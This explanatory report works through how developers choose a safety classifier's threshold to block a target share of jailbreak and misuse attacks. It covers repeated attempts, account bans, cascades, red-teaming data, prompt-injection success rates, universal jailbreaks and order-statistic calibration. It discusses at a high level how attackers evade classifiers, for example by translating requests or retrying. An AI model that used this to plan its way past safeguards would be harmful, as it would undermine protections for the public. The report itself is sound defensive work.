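# Choosing a classifier threshold to block a target share of attacks when labelled attacks are few

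## What is a target block rate, and why are labelled attacks scarce?

A safety classifier is a program that reads what people send to an AI system, and sometimes the system's replies, and estimates how likely each exchange is to be an attempt at misuse. Developers run these classifiers alongside large language models to catch requests for dangerous help and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifiers Anthropic uses to guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of probes to catch cyber-attack requests to Google's Gemini. Probes are small classifiers that take the guarded model's internal activations as input.

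The classifier gives each input a score, which is higher the more the input looks like an attack. The developer chooses a threshold, and the system blocks every input that scores at or above it, so lowering the threshold blocks more inputs. A target block rate is the share of attacks the system must block, for example at least 95%. *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) points out that some guardrails return only a verdict of block or allow. Developers who use one of these have no threshold to move and must adjust something else, such as the judging model's instructions.

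### Block rate, false-positive rate and the curve between them

Suppose that a classifier has scored ten attacks and ten legitimate requests. The numbers are invented.

| Attacks | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 0.84 | 0.33 |
| 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 0.23 | 0.03 |

If the threshold is 0.70, the system blocks the seven of ten attacks that score at least that much. The block rate (the share of attacks that the system blocks, also called recall or the true-positive rate) is then 70%, and the missed-attack rate is 30%. The system also blocks one legitimate request, which scores 0.81, so the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate inputs that the system blocks) is 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 blocks nine attacks and three legitimate requests, which raises the block rate to 90%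 and the false-positive rate to 30%. The last attack scores only 0.23, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also block six of the ten legitimate requests.

Statisticians plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the block rate on the vertical. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above every score and the system blocks nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up one step for each attack blocked and right one step for each legitimate request blocked. For the scores above, the block rate reaches 50% before the first false positive, 70% at a false-positive rate of 10%, and 90% at 30%. It stays at 90% until the false-positive rate reaches 60%, where the last attack raises it to 100%. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve, so getting above it requires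 a better classifier.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the chance that a randomly picked attack outscores a randomly picked legitimate request. In the table that happens in 87 of the 100 possible pairs, so the area is 0.87. But the area averages over all thresholds, and a deployed system uses only one. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much a detector's performance at one threshold can differ from what its area suggests. They tested one detector on the model Llama-2 against a family of attacks (variants of one technique) that append a suffix to the harmful request. The area was 0.942, which would usually suggest a good classifier. The detector caught 11.4% of the family at a threshold with a false-positive rate of 5.4%, but all of it at a threshold with a rate of 7.6%, because most of the attack scores were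 just below the first threshold.

### Two ways of setting a threshold

A developer can fix the false-positive rate and accept whatever block rate results. Without using any attack scores, the developer scores a collection of legitimate requests, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that only the permitted share lies at or above it. If the developer of the toy classifier permits 10%, the threshold can go anywhere above 0.66 and up to 0.81, and a threshold at the lower end of that range blocks seven attacks. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses this method with about 100 safe samples and the 90th percentile of their scores, while Tehabsim and colleagues use 200 curated prompts or about 1,000 from real users.

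Alternatively, the developer can fix the block rate and accept the resulting false positives. This time the developer sorts the attacks by score. To block 90% of the attacks in the table, the threshold must be 0.48 or lower. Lowering it further can't reduce false positives, so the best choice is 0.48, which blocks three in ten legitimate requests.

The case for fixing the block rate is that missing an attack is worse than blocking a legitimate request. Jawad and colleagues argue that a missed attack can expose the system behind the classifier, whereas a wrongly blocked request mainly makes the system less useful. They therefore maximise the share of legitimate requests that pass, subject to a ceiling on the missed-attack rate. This is an older idea in statistics called Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the rate of the more serious error and then makes the other as low as that limit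 allows. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) motivates it with cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that she is healthy is far worse than telling a healthy patient that she is sick.

Working systems mix the two approaches. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a CrowdStrike detector for suspicious directory queries with three settings. Two cap false alarms per customer per day, one at fewer than 1 and the other at fewer than 0.5. The third requires a true-positive rate of at least 30% and then minimises false positives. Cunningham and colleagues use a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute passes suspicious exchanges to a second that needs more and makes the decision. They set the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public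 collection of real conversations, and the first to flag the vast majority of their known attacks.

Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate takes mainly legitimate traffic, which any system in use produces in bulk. That traffic has to resemble what the detector will see in use. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on curated instructions and applied it to real users' prompts, the same detector blocked between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. Collecting more representative traffic fixes this, and such traffic is easy to get.

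Setting the block rate requires labelled attacks, because the scores of legitimate inputs don't show where attack scores lie. If every attack score in the left-hand column of the table were 0.3 lower and the legitimate scores in the right-hand column stayed the same, the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate would not change, but the block rate would fall from 70% to 10%. Real detectors show differences this large between types of attack. One of the published detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2 caught 96.3% of a set of jailbreaks from the wild and 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu, using the same threshold for both.

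### Why attacks are hard to come by

Attacks are a tiny part of traffic. Over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Even if every flag was a real attack, a developer would have to go through 400,000 queries to find 200 attacks, leaving aside those the classifiers missed. If only one flag in a hundred was real, the developer would have to go through 40 million. The same difficulty arises wherever the important class is rare. For example, Tong and colleagues tried to predict state-led mass killings using 6,365 observations, of which 60 were positive.

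The alternative is to pay people to attack the system, a practice called red-teaming. Anthropic offered top bounties of $25,000 to $35,000. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on its final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Whether attacks are scarce therefore depends on whether failed attempts count. A bounty programme quickly produces many hostile attempts, and Cunningham and colleagues could test their probes on some 7,000 red-team exchanges. Attacks that would have obtained something dangerous are much rarer, and become rarer as models improve. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found so few successes against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in preliminary runs that its human audit of those two models used 200 random examples instead of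 a balance of successes and failures.

Someone also has to decide which inputs are attacks. This is hard even for experts in computer security, where a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked resembles an attacker's question but is ordinary study material. Kramár and colleagues had security experts curate and label both their short attack prompts and their legitimate lookalikes. Automatic labelling is cheaper but misses many successful attacks. On 600 examples with human labels, the three automated evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. Automatic labels can also be false positives. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 replies that a standard automated judge had marked harmful, only three met a stricter test of actionable harm. Both checks concern labels on the model's replies, not on prompts, but a developer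 who keeps only successful attacks relies on reply labels to identify them.

Finally, a technique that nobody has used yet has no examples, and even known techniques have patchy coverage. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) reports that no single collection covers the known ways of spreading an attack over several turns. It fills the gaps with synthetic conversations, including some that escalate gradually over 9 to 32 turns. Synthetic attacks add labelled examples, but the classifier may score them differently from real ones.

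### The sample and the population

The rates computed from the table are sample rates, which describe only the ten attacks collected. The developer cares about the population rate, the share of all future attacks that the system would block. For a threshold *t*, the population missed-attack rate is the probability that an attack scores below *t*, and the sample rate is the number of collected attacks that score below *t* divided by the number collected. The developer can observe only the sample rate, which can make a threshold look better than it is when the sample is small. A threshold that blocks 70% of all attacks will block at least nine out of ten in about 15% of samples of ten attacks.

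More data shrinks the gap but does not make it safe to set the threshold directly from the sample. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 1,000 points each, with about half the points in the class whose errors matter more (the counterpart of attacks here). In each data set, they pushed the threshold as far as they could while keeping that class's sample error at or below 5%. The population error was also below 5% in only about half of the data sets. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better. This happens because the rule leaves no margin, and a sample is by chance slightly easier than the population about as often as it is slightly harder.

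The requirement therefore needs two numbers. The target miss rate, α, is the highest missed-attack rate the developer will allow. The failure probability, δ, is the accepted chance that the collected attacks lead to a threshold whose population missed-attack rate exceeds α. Certifying a threshold means showing from data, at confidence 1 − δ, that its population missed-attack rate is at most α.

The attacks used to set the threshold form the calibration set, and the developer must keep them out of training. Training raises the classifier's scores on the attacks in its training data, so a threshold low enough to block the target share of those attacks will be too high for new ones. The guarantee that Tong and colleagues prove assumes that the calibration attacks are independent of the data used to train the classifier. Jawad and colleagues split their data into three parts for the same reason,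 using one to build the guardrail, one to certify it and one for a final test.

Removing duplicate prompts is not enough to keep training attacks separate from held-out ones. Cunningham and colleagues test their probes only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, presumably because one person's attacks resemble each other. Kramár and colleagues started with 2,147 long attack prompts but discarded 1,711 that were derived from requests already in the training data, leaving 436. Separation also leaves fewer attacks for each purpose, since an attack used to train the classifier cannot also be used to set its threshold. The standard procedure of Tong and colleagues uses half of the important class (here, attacks) for training and half for setting the threshold, so a developer with 400 labelled attacks would have 200 for each.

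### The running example

This report uses that developer as its running example. The developer has a calibration set of 200 labelled attacks, none of them used in training, and the classifier has scored each one. The target block rate is 95%, so α is 5%. The developer wants 95% confidence that the threshold meets the target, so δ is also 5%.

The 95% block rate means that the system should stop at least 95 of every 100 attacks on average. The 95% confidence means that if many developers each collected 200 attacks from the same source and followed the same procedure, no more than one in twenty should end up with a threshold whose population block rate is below 95%. We assume for now that the 200 attacks are independent draws from the attacks the system will face. Based on the simulation above, a threshold that lets exactly ten of them through blocks 95% of the sample but has roughly an even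 chance of missing the target in the population. The threshold must therefore be lower, by an amount still to be determined.

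## What block rate per attempt does a security goal require?

A block rate is the chance of stopping a single attack, but an attacker who fails can try again. A security goal therefore has to cover all of an attacker's attempts. For example, it might require that someone who makes 100 attempts has less than a 10% chance of getting anything through. The developer in the running example picked a 95% block rate without asking what goal of that kind it would meet.

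### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *m* of getting through (the missed-attack rate), regardless of earlier attempts. The classifier blocks all *k* attempts with probability (1 − *m*)^*k*, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*. At a 95% block rate (*m* = 0.05) and 20 attempts, that probability is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the same formula to show that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

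The developer finds the block rate a goal requires by solving for *m*. If the chance of success over *k* attempts may be at most *g*, then *m* may be at most 1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*k*).

| Attempts | Attacker's chance of success at a 95% block rate | Block rate that holds the chance to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 94.87% |
| 10 | 40% | 98.96% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.48% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.90% |
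| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.99% |

A 95% block rate meets the 10% goal for at most two attempts. To meet it for 100 attempts, the classifier must let through no more than about one attack in 950, rather than one in 20.

A simpler rule divides the permitted chance of success by the number of attempts. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, sets targets this way for guards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. For a 10% goal and 100 attempts, the rule gives a missed-attack rate of 0.1%, which is slightly stricter than the formula's 0.105% but does not require the attempts to be independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the rule meets the goal however the attempts are related, as long as no attempt has a missed-attack rate above the target.

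### Account bans

A developer can also limit the number of attempts by closing an account after *b* blocked attempts. The attacker gets nothing from the account only if the classifier blocks the first *b* attempts, so the chance of success per account is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*b*. With a 95% block rate and a ban after three blocks, this chance is 14%. An attacker with ten accounts gets 30 attempts and a 79% chance, so the value of a ban depends on how hard it is to open another account.

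Banning users after their first block would be stricter, but it would also ban ordinary users. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 legitimate requests will be blocked once on average. If false positives fall at random, banning after one block would close 63% of such users' accounts, and banning after three would close 8%.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring separately how much time an attacker loses to a ban. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level.) Red-teamers keep their accounts during the main test, because constant bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty to their score. The size of the penalty comes from a different red team, which tries to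 get around the identity checks on new accounts.

### Several classifiers

Suppose two classifiers examine each input and either can block it. An attack gets through only if both miss it. If each blocks 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, the combined missed-attack rate is 10% of 10%, or 1%, and the block rate is 99%. If both miss the same attacks, the block rate remains 90%. Ray uses a standard result in probability to show that, for two such classifiers, the combined missed-attack rate can be anything from zero to the smaller of the two separate rates.

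Two classifiers that each block 90% of attacks are guaranteed to block only 90% together, because they might miss the same attacks. They will probably share many misses if they learned from similar data. The developer can measure the overlap by running both on the same attacks. When each misses 20 of 200, they should share about two misses if the misses are independent, but they could share all 20.

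If a cascade blocks an input only when both stages flag it, an attack gets through when either stage misses it. Stages with block rates of 98% and 97% miss 2% and 3% of attacks. In the worst case these are different attacks, so the cascade misses 5% and blocks only 95%. If the misses were independent, it would block 95.06%, so a developer loses almost nothing by planning for the worst case. If the 97% comes from testing the second stage only on attacks that the first had flagged, the cascade's block rate is exactly the product of the two rates, whether or not the stages are independent.

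### What counts as one attempt?

The formula works only if *m* and *k* count the same thing. Suppose a classifier catches 30% of harmful messages and ends the conversation at the first one it catches. If an attack takes eight harmful messages and the misses are independent, 6% of attacks get through, so the block rate is 30% per message but 94% per conversation. Using the wrong rate in the formula gives a meaningless answer.

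The required block rate also depends on how many successes the attacker needs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) compares counting a request as broken if any attempt works with counting it as broken only if every attempt works. If a jailbreak works half the time, ten attempts give a success rate of 99.9% by the first measure and 0.1% by the second. An attacker who wants one secret needs a single success, but one who wants guidance through a long project needs closer to reliable access.

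Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that people without expertise would need answers to dozens of queries, over weeks or months, to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If misses were independent, even a modest block rate would make getting that many answers very hard. With a 95% block rate and a ban after three blocks, an attacker would have a 14% chance of getting at least one answer from an account before the ban, and a 1.4% chance of getting at least two.

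That calculation does not hold for an attacker who has a universal jailbreak, because every query gets through. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an automatic or trivially easy procedure for turning any question into a prompt that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. When Anthropic introduced these safeguards, it said they do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to protect single, commonly available facts. In a public challenge on an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, and four did so on all eight.

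### When attempts depend on each other

Suppose there are 20 attack techniques, and a classifier always misses one and always blocks the other 19. A randomly chosen technique therefore has a 5% chance of getting through. An attacker who picks one technique at random and repeats it has a 5% chance of success, however many attempts he makes. If he picks at random every time, his attempts are independent, and his chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If he never repeats a technique that failed, he is certain to succeed within 20 attempts. The results differ because the independence of attempts depends on how the attacker chooses techniques as well as on the classifier.

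The formula overstates the risk when some requests are harder to get through than others and the attacker keeps trying the same one. Each failure is evidence that the request is a hard one, so the next attempt is less likely than average to work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between zero and one. It fits the distribution to a few attempts per request, then predicts success over many. For a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, whose average is 5%, the chance of success over 20 attempts is 51%, compared with 64% from the formula. Over 100 attempts it is 84%, compared with 99.4%.

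Published tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, show the same pattern. The figures are for attacks on whole systems rather than a classifier's missed-attack rates, but the formula should apply to them equally.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% over 15 | 3.0% |
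| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% over 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% over 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% over 100 | 99% |

The measurements for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 come from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula overestimates the risk in every case, and by more as the number of attempts grows. A developer who relies on it will set a stricter target than these attacks require. The measured risk still rises substantially with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that, without added safeguards, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%.

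The formula instead underestimates the risk when attackers learn from their failures. If the chance of getting through starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, whereas the formula with *m* fixed at 1% gives 18%. Dividing the permitted risk by the number of attempts doesn't fix this, because the success rate on later attempts exceeds the target. Human red-teamers do learn from failed attempts. In Anthropic's challenge, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the automatic grader to answer the sixth question.

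A block can also change what an AI agent does next. Ray ran the same 389 tasks with and without a guard on the agent's actions. For one guard, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent and five only when it was present. For a weaker guard, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a guard present as proof that blocking affects later behaviour. If so, a missed-attack rate measured without the guard can't predict the overall risk.

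Resending the same input doesn't help an attacker get past a classifier that reads only the input and always gives it the same score. Resending can work if the model's reply varies. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak. Their stricter evaluator found no harmful answers after one try each, but after 100 tries each it found a harmful answer to half of the requests.

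### Getting past the classifier and getting harmful help

An attack that the classifier misses may still fail because the model refuses or gives a useless answer. If the classifier misses a share *m* of attacks, and a share *h* of those misses gives the attacker real help, the chance of harm per attempt is *m* × *h*. With *h* at 20%, keeping the chance of any harm over 100 attempts below 10% requires a block rate of about 99.5%, compared with 99.9% if every miss caused harm.

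Estimates of *h* depend heavily on how the answers are judged. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. Under a test that only looked for phrases of refusal, 96.0% of the attacks succeeded. When a language model also judged how specific and convincing the answers were, the figure was 2.7%. Many of the answers that the first test counted as successes only translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the language model's judgments against human labels, so the true figure is uncertain, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in strictness.

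Even when a jailbreak gets a helpful answer, that answer may be worse than one from an unguarded model. In Anthropic's challenge, successful jailbreaks scored lower on average than an unguarded model on seven of the eight questions (6.0 against 9.6 on the sixth, for example). Some of this gap comes from the challenge's rules, because red-teamers moved on as soon as they had a passing score.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker also depends on what other tools are available. The draft severity scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for cybersecurity jailbreaks gives the lowest rating to any jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. Finding the Log4Shell software flaw would have counted as serious in December 2021, but it adds nothing now that every scanner detects the flaw. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a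 true jailbreak must both get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with high-risk activities. A developer has an obvious interest in such a narrow definition, but a jailbreak can get past safeguards without giving meaningful help.

A developer who includes *h* in the target must avoid counting it twice. Anthropic tested one release candidate on two collections of attacks. The candidate blocked 99.7% of known jailbreaks applied to 25 biology questions, and 98.3% of attacks from an earlier bounty programme that had drawn at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. Over 20 independent attempts, an attacker would have a 6% chance of getting at least one through at the first rate and a 29% chance at the second. The second collection already excludes attacks that fail to produce help, so multiplying its missed-attack rate by *h* would understate the risk.

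### How published safety cases set the target

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, recommends in its post *Principles for safeguard evaluation* that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what assumptions they are making. It leaves the block rate to the developer. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective. It sketches composite "safeguard levels" that would indicate which kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. Developers do not publish comparable measurements. Of four whose documents VentureBeat compared in 2026, only Anthropic showed how the success rate of prompt injection rises with the number of attempts.

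Anthropic's report on its safeguards sets no numerical target for robustness. It argues that nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons from real-world statistics, and instead judges the safeguards by whether they put significant obstacles in the most likely paths to harm. Its closest equivalent to a numerical target is a forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on at most 10–20% of days.

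Clymer and colleagues start from a ceiling on expected harm, but they derive a requirement in hours. Their hypothetical developer has red-teamers seek answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long each answer takes. Suppose an attacker would need 20 days of work with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards adds 30 days. The attacker's chance of success after 50 days is then what it would have been after 20 without safeguards, and many people will have given up by then. Expected annual harm is *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, where *a* is the number of people who try each year, *D* the damage if one succeeds, *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of how long people persist. The developer subtracts the harm expected with no AI assistant and checks that the remainder is below the ceiling. They concede that some assumptions in this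 calculation are false, such as a fixed number of attempts per year, and propose choosing cautious values.

If attempts are independent, we can convert the number of hours an attack should take into a required block rate. Suppose that causing harm takes 100 answers, that each attempt takes ten minutes, and that having to spend 1,000 hours would deter enough people. An attacker can make 6,000 attempts in that time, or 60 per answer, so the classifier may miss at most one attempt in 60, which is a block rate of 98.3%. At the running example's 95%, the attacker needs 20 attempts per answer on average and finishes in about 333 hours.

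A universal jailbreak could shorten this further. The four people who answered all eight questions in Anthropic's challenge took 50 hours on average, but someone who can reuse their method does not have to start over on each new question. This is a reason to measure the hours directly, as Clymer and colleagues do, and to keep measuring after release. In their example simulation, risk exceeds the ceiling three months after a universal jailbreak appears, and the developer commits to responding within one month. They warn that the approach is hard to justify where a few answers are enough to do serious damage.

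## How is the target turned into a threshold?

The developer in the running example has 200 attack scores, and would usually sort them from lowest to highest and use one as the threshold. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, and we assume for now that no two attacks have the same score, the system blocks that attack and all those above it, and misses the *k* − 1 attacks below it. Any higher threshold would miss at least one more calibration attack, and a slightly lower one would block more legitimate requests without catching any more calibration attacks. The developer therefore only has to decide how large *k* may be.

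Suppose the twelve lowest of the 200 scores are these invented numbers, and the other 188 are all higher.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

### The plug-in rule

The simplest rule treats the sample as the population. A target miss rate of 5% allows 10 misses in 200 attacks, so the threshold is the eleventh-lowest score, 0.34. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule because it uses a quantile of the sample (the score below which a given share of the collected attacks falls) in place of the unknown population quantile.

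This rule fails to block the target share of attacks in about 58% of calibration sets. The failure rate is above half because the eleventh-lowest score is the highest threshold the sample permits. Collecting more attacks barely lowers it. With 2,000 attacks and 100 misses allowed, the rule still fails about 53% of the time.

This fits the simulation by Tong and colleagues, in which about half of the classifiers exceeded their limit. The calculation gives a failure rate of 55% for the roughly 500 points in the class they wanted to protect. They also tried a seemingly more careful method, drawing a ROC curve on separate test data and picking the threshold nearest the limit on the safe side. None of the resulting classifiers exceeded the limit on the test data, but about 30% did so in the population. This rate is presumably lower than one half because stopping at the nearest available threshold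 leaves a small margin.

Anyone who computes a quantile with standard software may be using the plug-in rule without noticing. In *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, a study of thresholds for detectors that monitor industrial control systems, Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021) note that common statistical packages estimate a quantile from one or two neighbouring values in the sorted sample, often by taking the midpoint. For the 5% quantile of 200 scores, the midpoint lies between the tenth and eleventh lowest, at 0.335 in the example. A threshold set there has a failure probability between 45% and 58%, depending on how attack scores are distributed within that gap.

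In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the plug-in rule with the direction reversed, blocking low values instead of high ones. Their proposed defence against people who retrain a released model on harmful examples adds a layer that computes a ratio for each training example, which tends to be lower for harmful ones. If the ratio is at or below a threshold, the layer stops the example from changing the earlier parts of the model. To block a share *b* of harmful examples, they sort the ratios of *n* harmful reference examples from lowest to highest and set the threshold to the one at position *bn*, rounded up. With 200 examples and a 95% target, the threshold is the 190th lowest ratio, which lets ten of the reference examples through. They give no confidence level for the result.

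Huang and colleagues' main experiments use a target of 100%, which puts the threshold at the highest ratio of any harmful reference example. For one data set, BeaverTails, 100 of the reference examples had played no part in building the layer. If these are independent draws from the examples a future attacker would use, blocking all 100 gives 95% confidence that at most about 3% of the attacker's examples would be missed. For the other two data sets, they used the same 100 examples to build the layer and set the threshold, and their simulated attacker then trained on those 100, so blocking all of them is no evidence about new examples. With the 100% target, every safe example got through on these two data sets, but only 79% or 69% did on BeaverTails, depending on the model.

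### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule that guarantees a limit on the average missed-attack rate. The rule assumes that the *n* = 200 calibration attacks and the next attack are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The next attack's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 scores. A threshold at the *k*-th lowest calibration score misses the next attack exactly when that attack's score is among the *k* lowest of the 201, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1).

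The threshold is the *k*th-lowest score among the calibration attacks, where *k* is the largest whole number for which *k*/(*n* + 1) is at most α. In the running example, *k*/201 must be at most 0.05, so *k* is 10. The threshold is the tenth-lowest score, 0.33, and nine calibration attacks fall below it. This condition is equivalent to (misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α, where the next attack is added to the sample and counted as a miss.

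Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the result for any loss with a known upper limit, not only for hits and misses, provided that a more cautious setting never increases the loss on any example. In one test, they used an image model that marks polyps in pictures of the gut, and aimed to keep the average share of a polyp left unmarked to at most 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images, tested on 781 others, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits of the data. The average missed share was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a large minority of the splits must have exceeded 10%. In a similar test with 4,000 calibration images, the average was 9.96% and the standard deviation 0.52 points. The excesses were smaller with more data, but they were still not rare because the average was so close to the target.

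These excesses are consistent with the guarantee, because it concerns an average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the calibration data and the new example. A developer who by chance draws unusually easy attacks will set the threshold too high, but other developers' overly strict thresholds offset this in the average.

How much the missed-attack rate varies between calibration sets can be calculated without knowing how the scores are distributed. For a threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, the population missed-attack rate has mean *k*/(*n* + 1) and variance *k*(*n* + 1 − *k*)/((*n* + 1)²(*n* + 2)). This is a standard result, which Umsonst and colleagues use for their detectors. With *n* = 200 and *k* = 10, the mean is 4.98% and the standard deviation is 1.5 percentage points. About 45% of calibration sets give a missed-attack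 rate above 5%, and one in twenty gives a rate above 7.7%.

*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a construction that improves on any valid rule of this type, again assuming only exchangeability. It can do little for the running example because the average missed-attack rate is already 4.98%, and no rule with the same guarantee could raise it by more than about 0.02 percentage points. There is more room for improvement when many scores are tied or losses are graded.

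### The order-statistic rule

The developer in the running example wants 95% confidence that the threshold in use meets the target, and neither of these rules provides that. Tong and colleagues give an algorithm that does, which they call an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces scores. It sets the threshold at an order statistic, which is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample, and calculates exactly how often a threshold at each rank would miss the target.

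Let *q* be the score below which exactly 5% of all future attacks fall. The developer doesn't know *q*, but can work out how often a threshold will exceed it.

1. A threshold at or below *q* misses at most 5% of attacks, and a threshold above *q* misses more. The rule therefore fails exactly when the *k*-th lowest calibration score is above *q*.
2. The *k*-th lowest score is above *q* exactly when at most *k* − 1 of the 200 calibration scores lie below *q*.
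3. Each calibration attack has a 5% chance of scoring below *q*, and the attacks are independent. The number below *q* therefore follows a binomial distribution with 200 trials and a probability of 5%, written Binomial(200, 0.05).
4. The failure probability is the chance that this number is at most *k* − 1.

In general, the rule chooses the largest *k* for which

P(Binomial(*n*, α) ≤ *k* − 1) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) α^*j* (1 − α)^(*n* − *j*) ≤ δ,

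where the sum runs from *j* = 0 to *k* − 1 and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* attacks from *n*.

For the running example, the developer adds up the binomial probabilities until the total passes 5%.

| Calibration attacks below *q* | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 0.90% |
| 4 | 1.74% | 2.64% |
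| 5 | 3.59% | 6.23% |

The total is 2.64% for four misses and 6.23% for five, so the developer can allow four. The threshold is the fifth-lowest score, 0.21, and the failure probability is 2.6%. (With fewer than 59 attacks, even a threshold at the lowest score would fail more than 5% of the time.) On average the threshold misses 5/201 of attacks, or 2.5%, so the developer has to aim for a block rate of about 97.5% to be confident of blocking 95%.

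The failure probability is well below the permitted 5% because the number of misses has to be whole. In theory, a developer could raise it to exactly 5% by choosing the threshold at random, taking the sixth-lowest score with probability 66% and the fifth-lowest otherwise. However, it would be hard to defend using the higher of two safety thresholds only because of a random draw. A threshold between the two scores would have a failure probability between 2.6% and 6.2%, but the exact value depends on the unknown distribution of attacks.

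Tong and colleagues label the classes the other way round. They call the protected class "class 0" and give it the low scores, so their error is a score that is too high. Their formula for 200 points gives the 196th lowest score. Here the protected class consists of attacks, which have high scores, so the error is a score that is too low. Reversing the order of the scores turns the 196th lowest into the fifth lowest. Their type I error is the missed-attack rate here, and their type II error is the safety classifier's false-positive rate, although many textbooks use "type I error" and "false positive" as synonyms.

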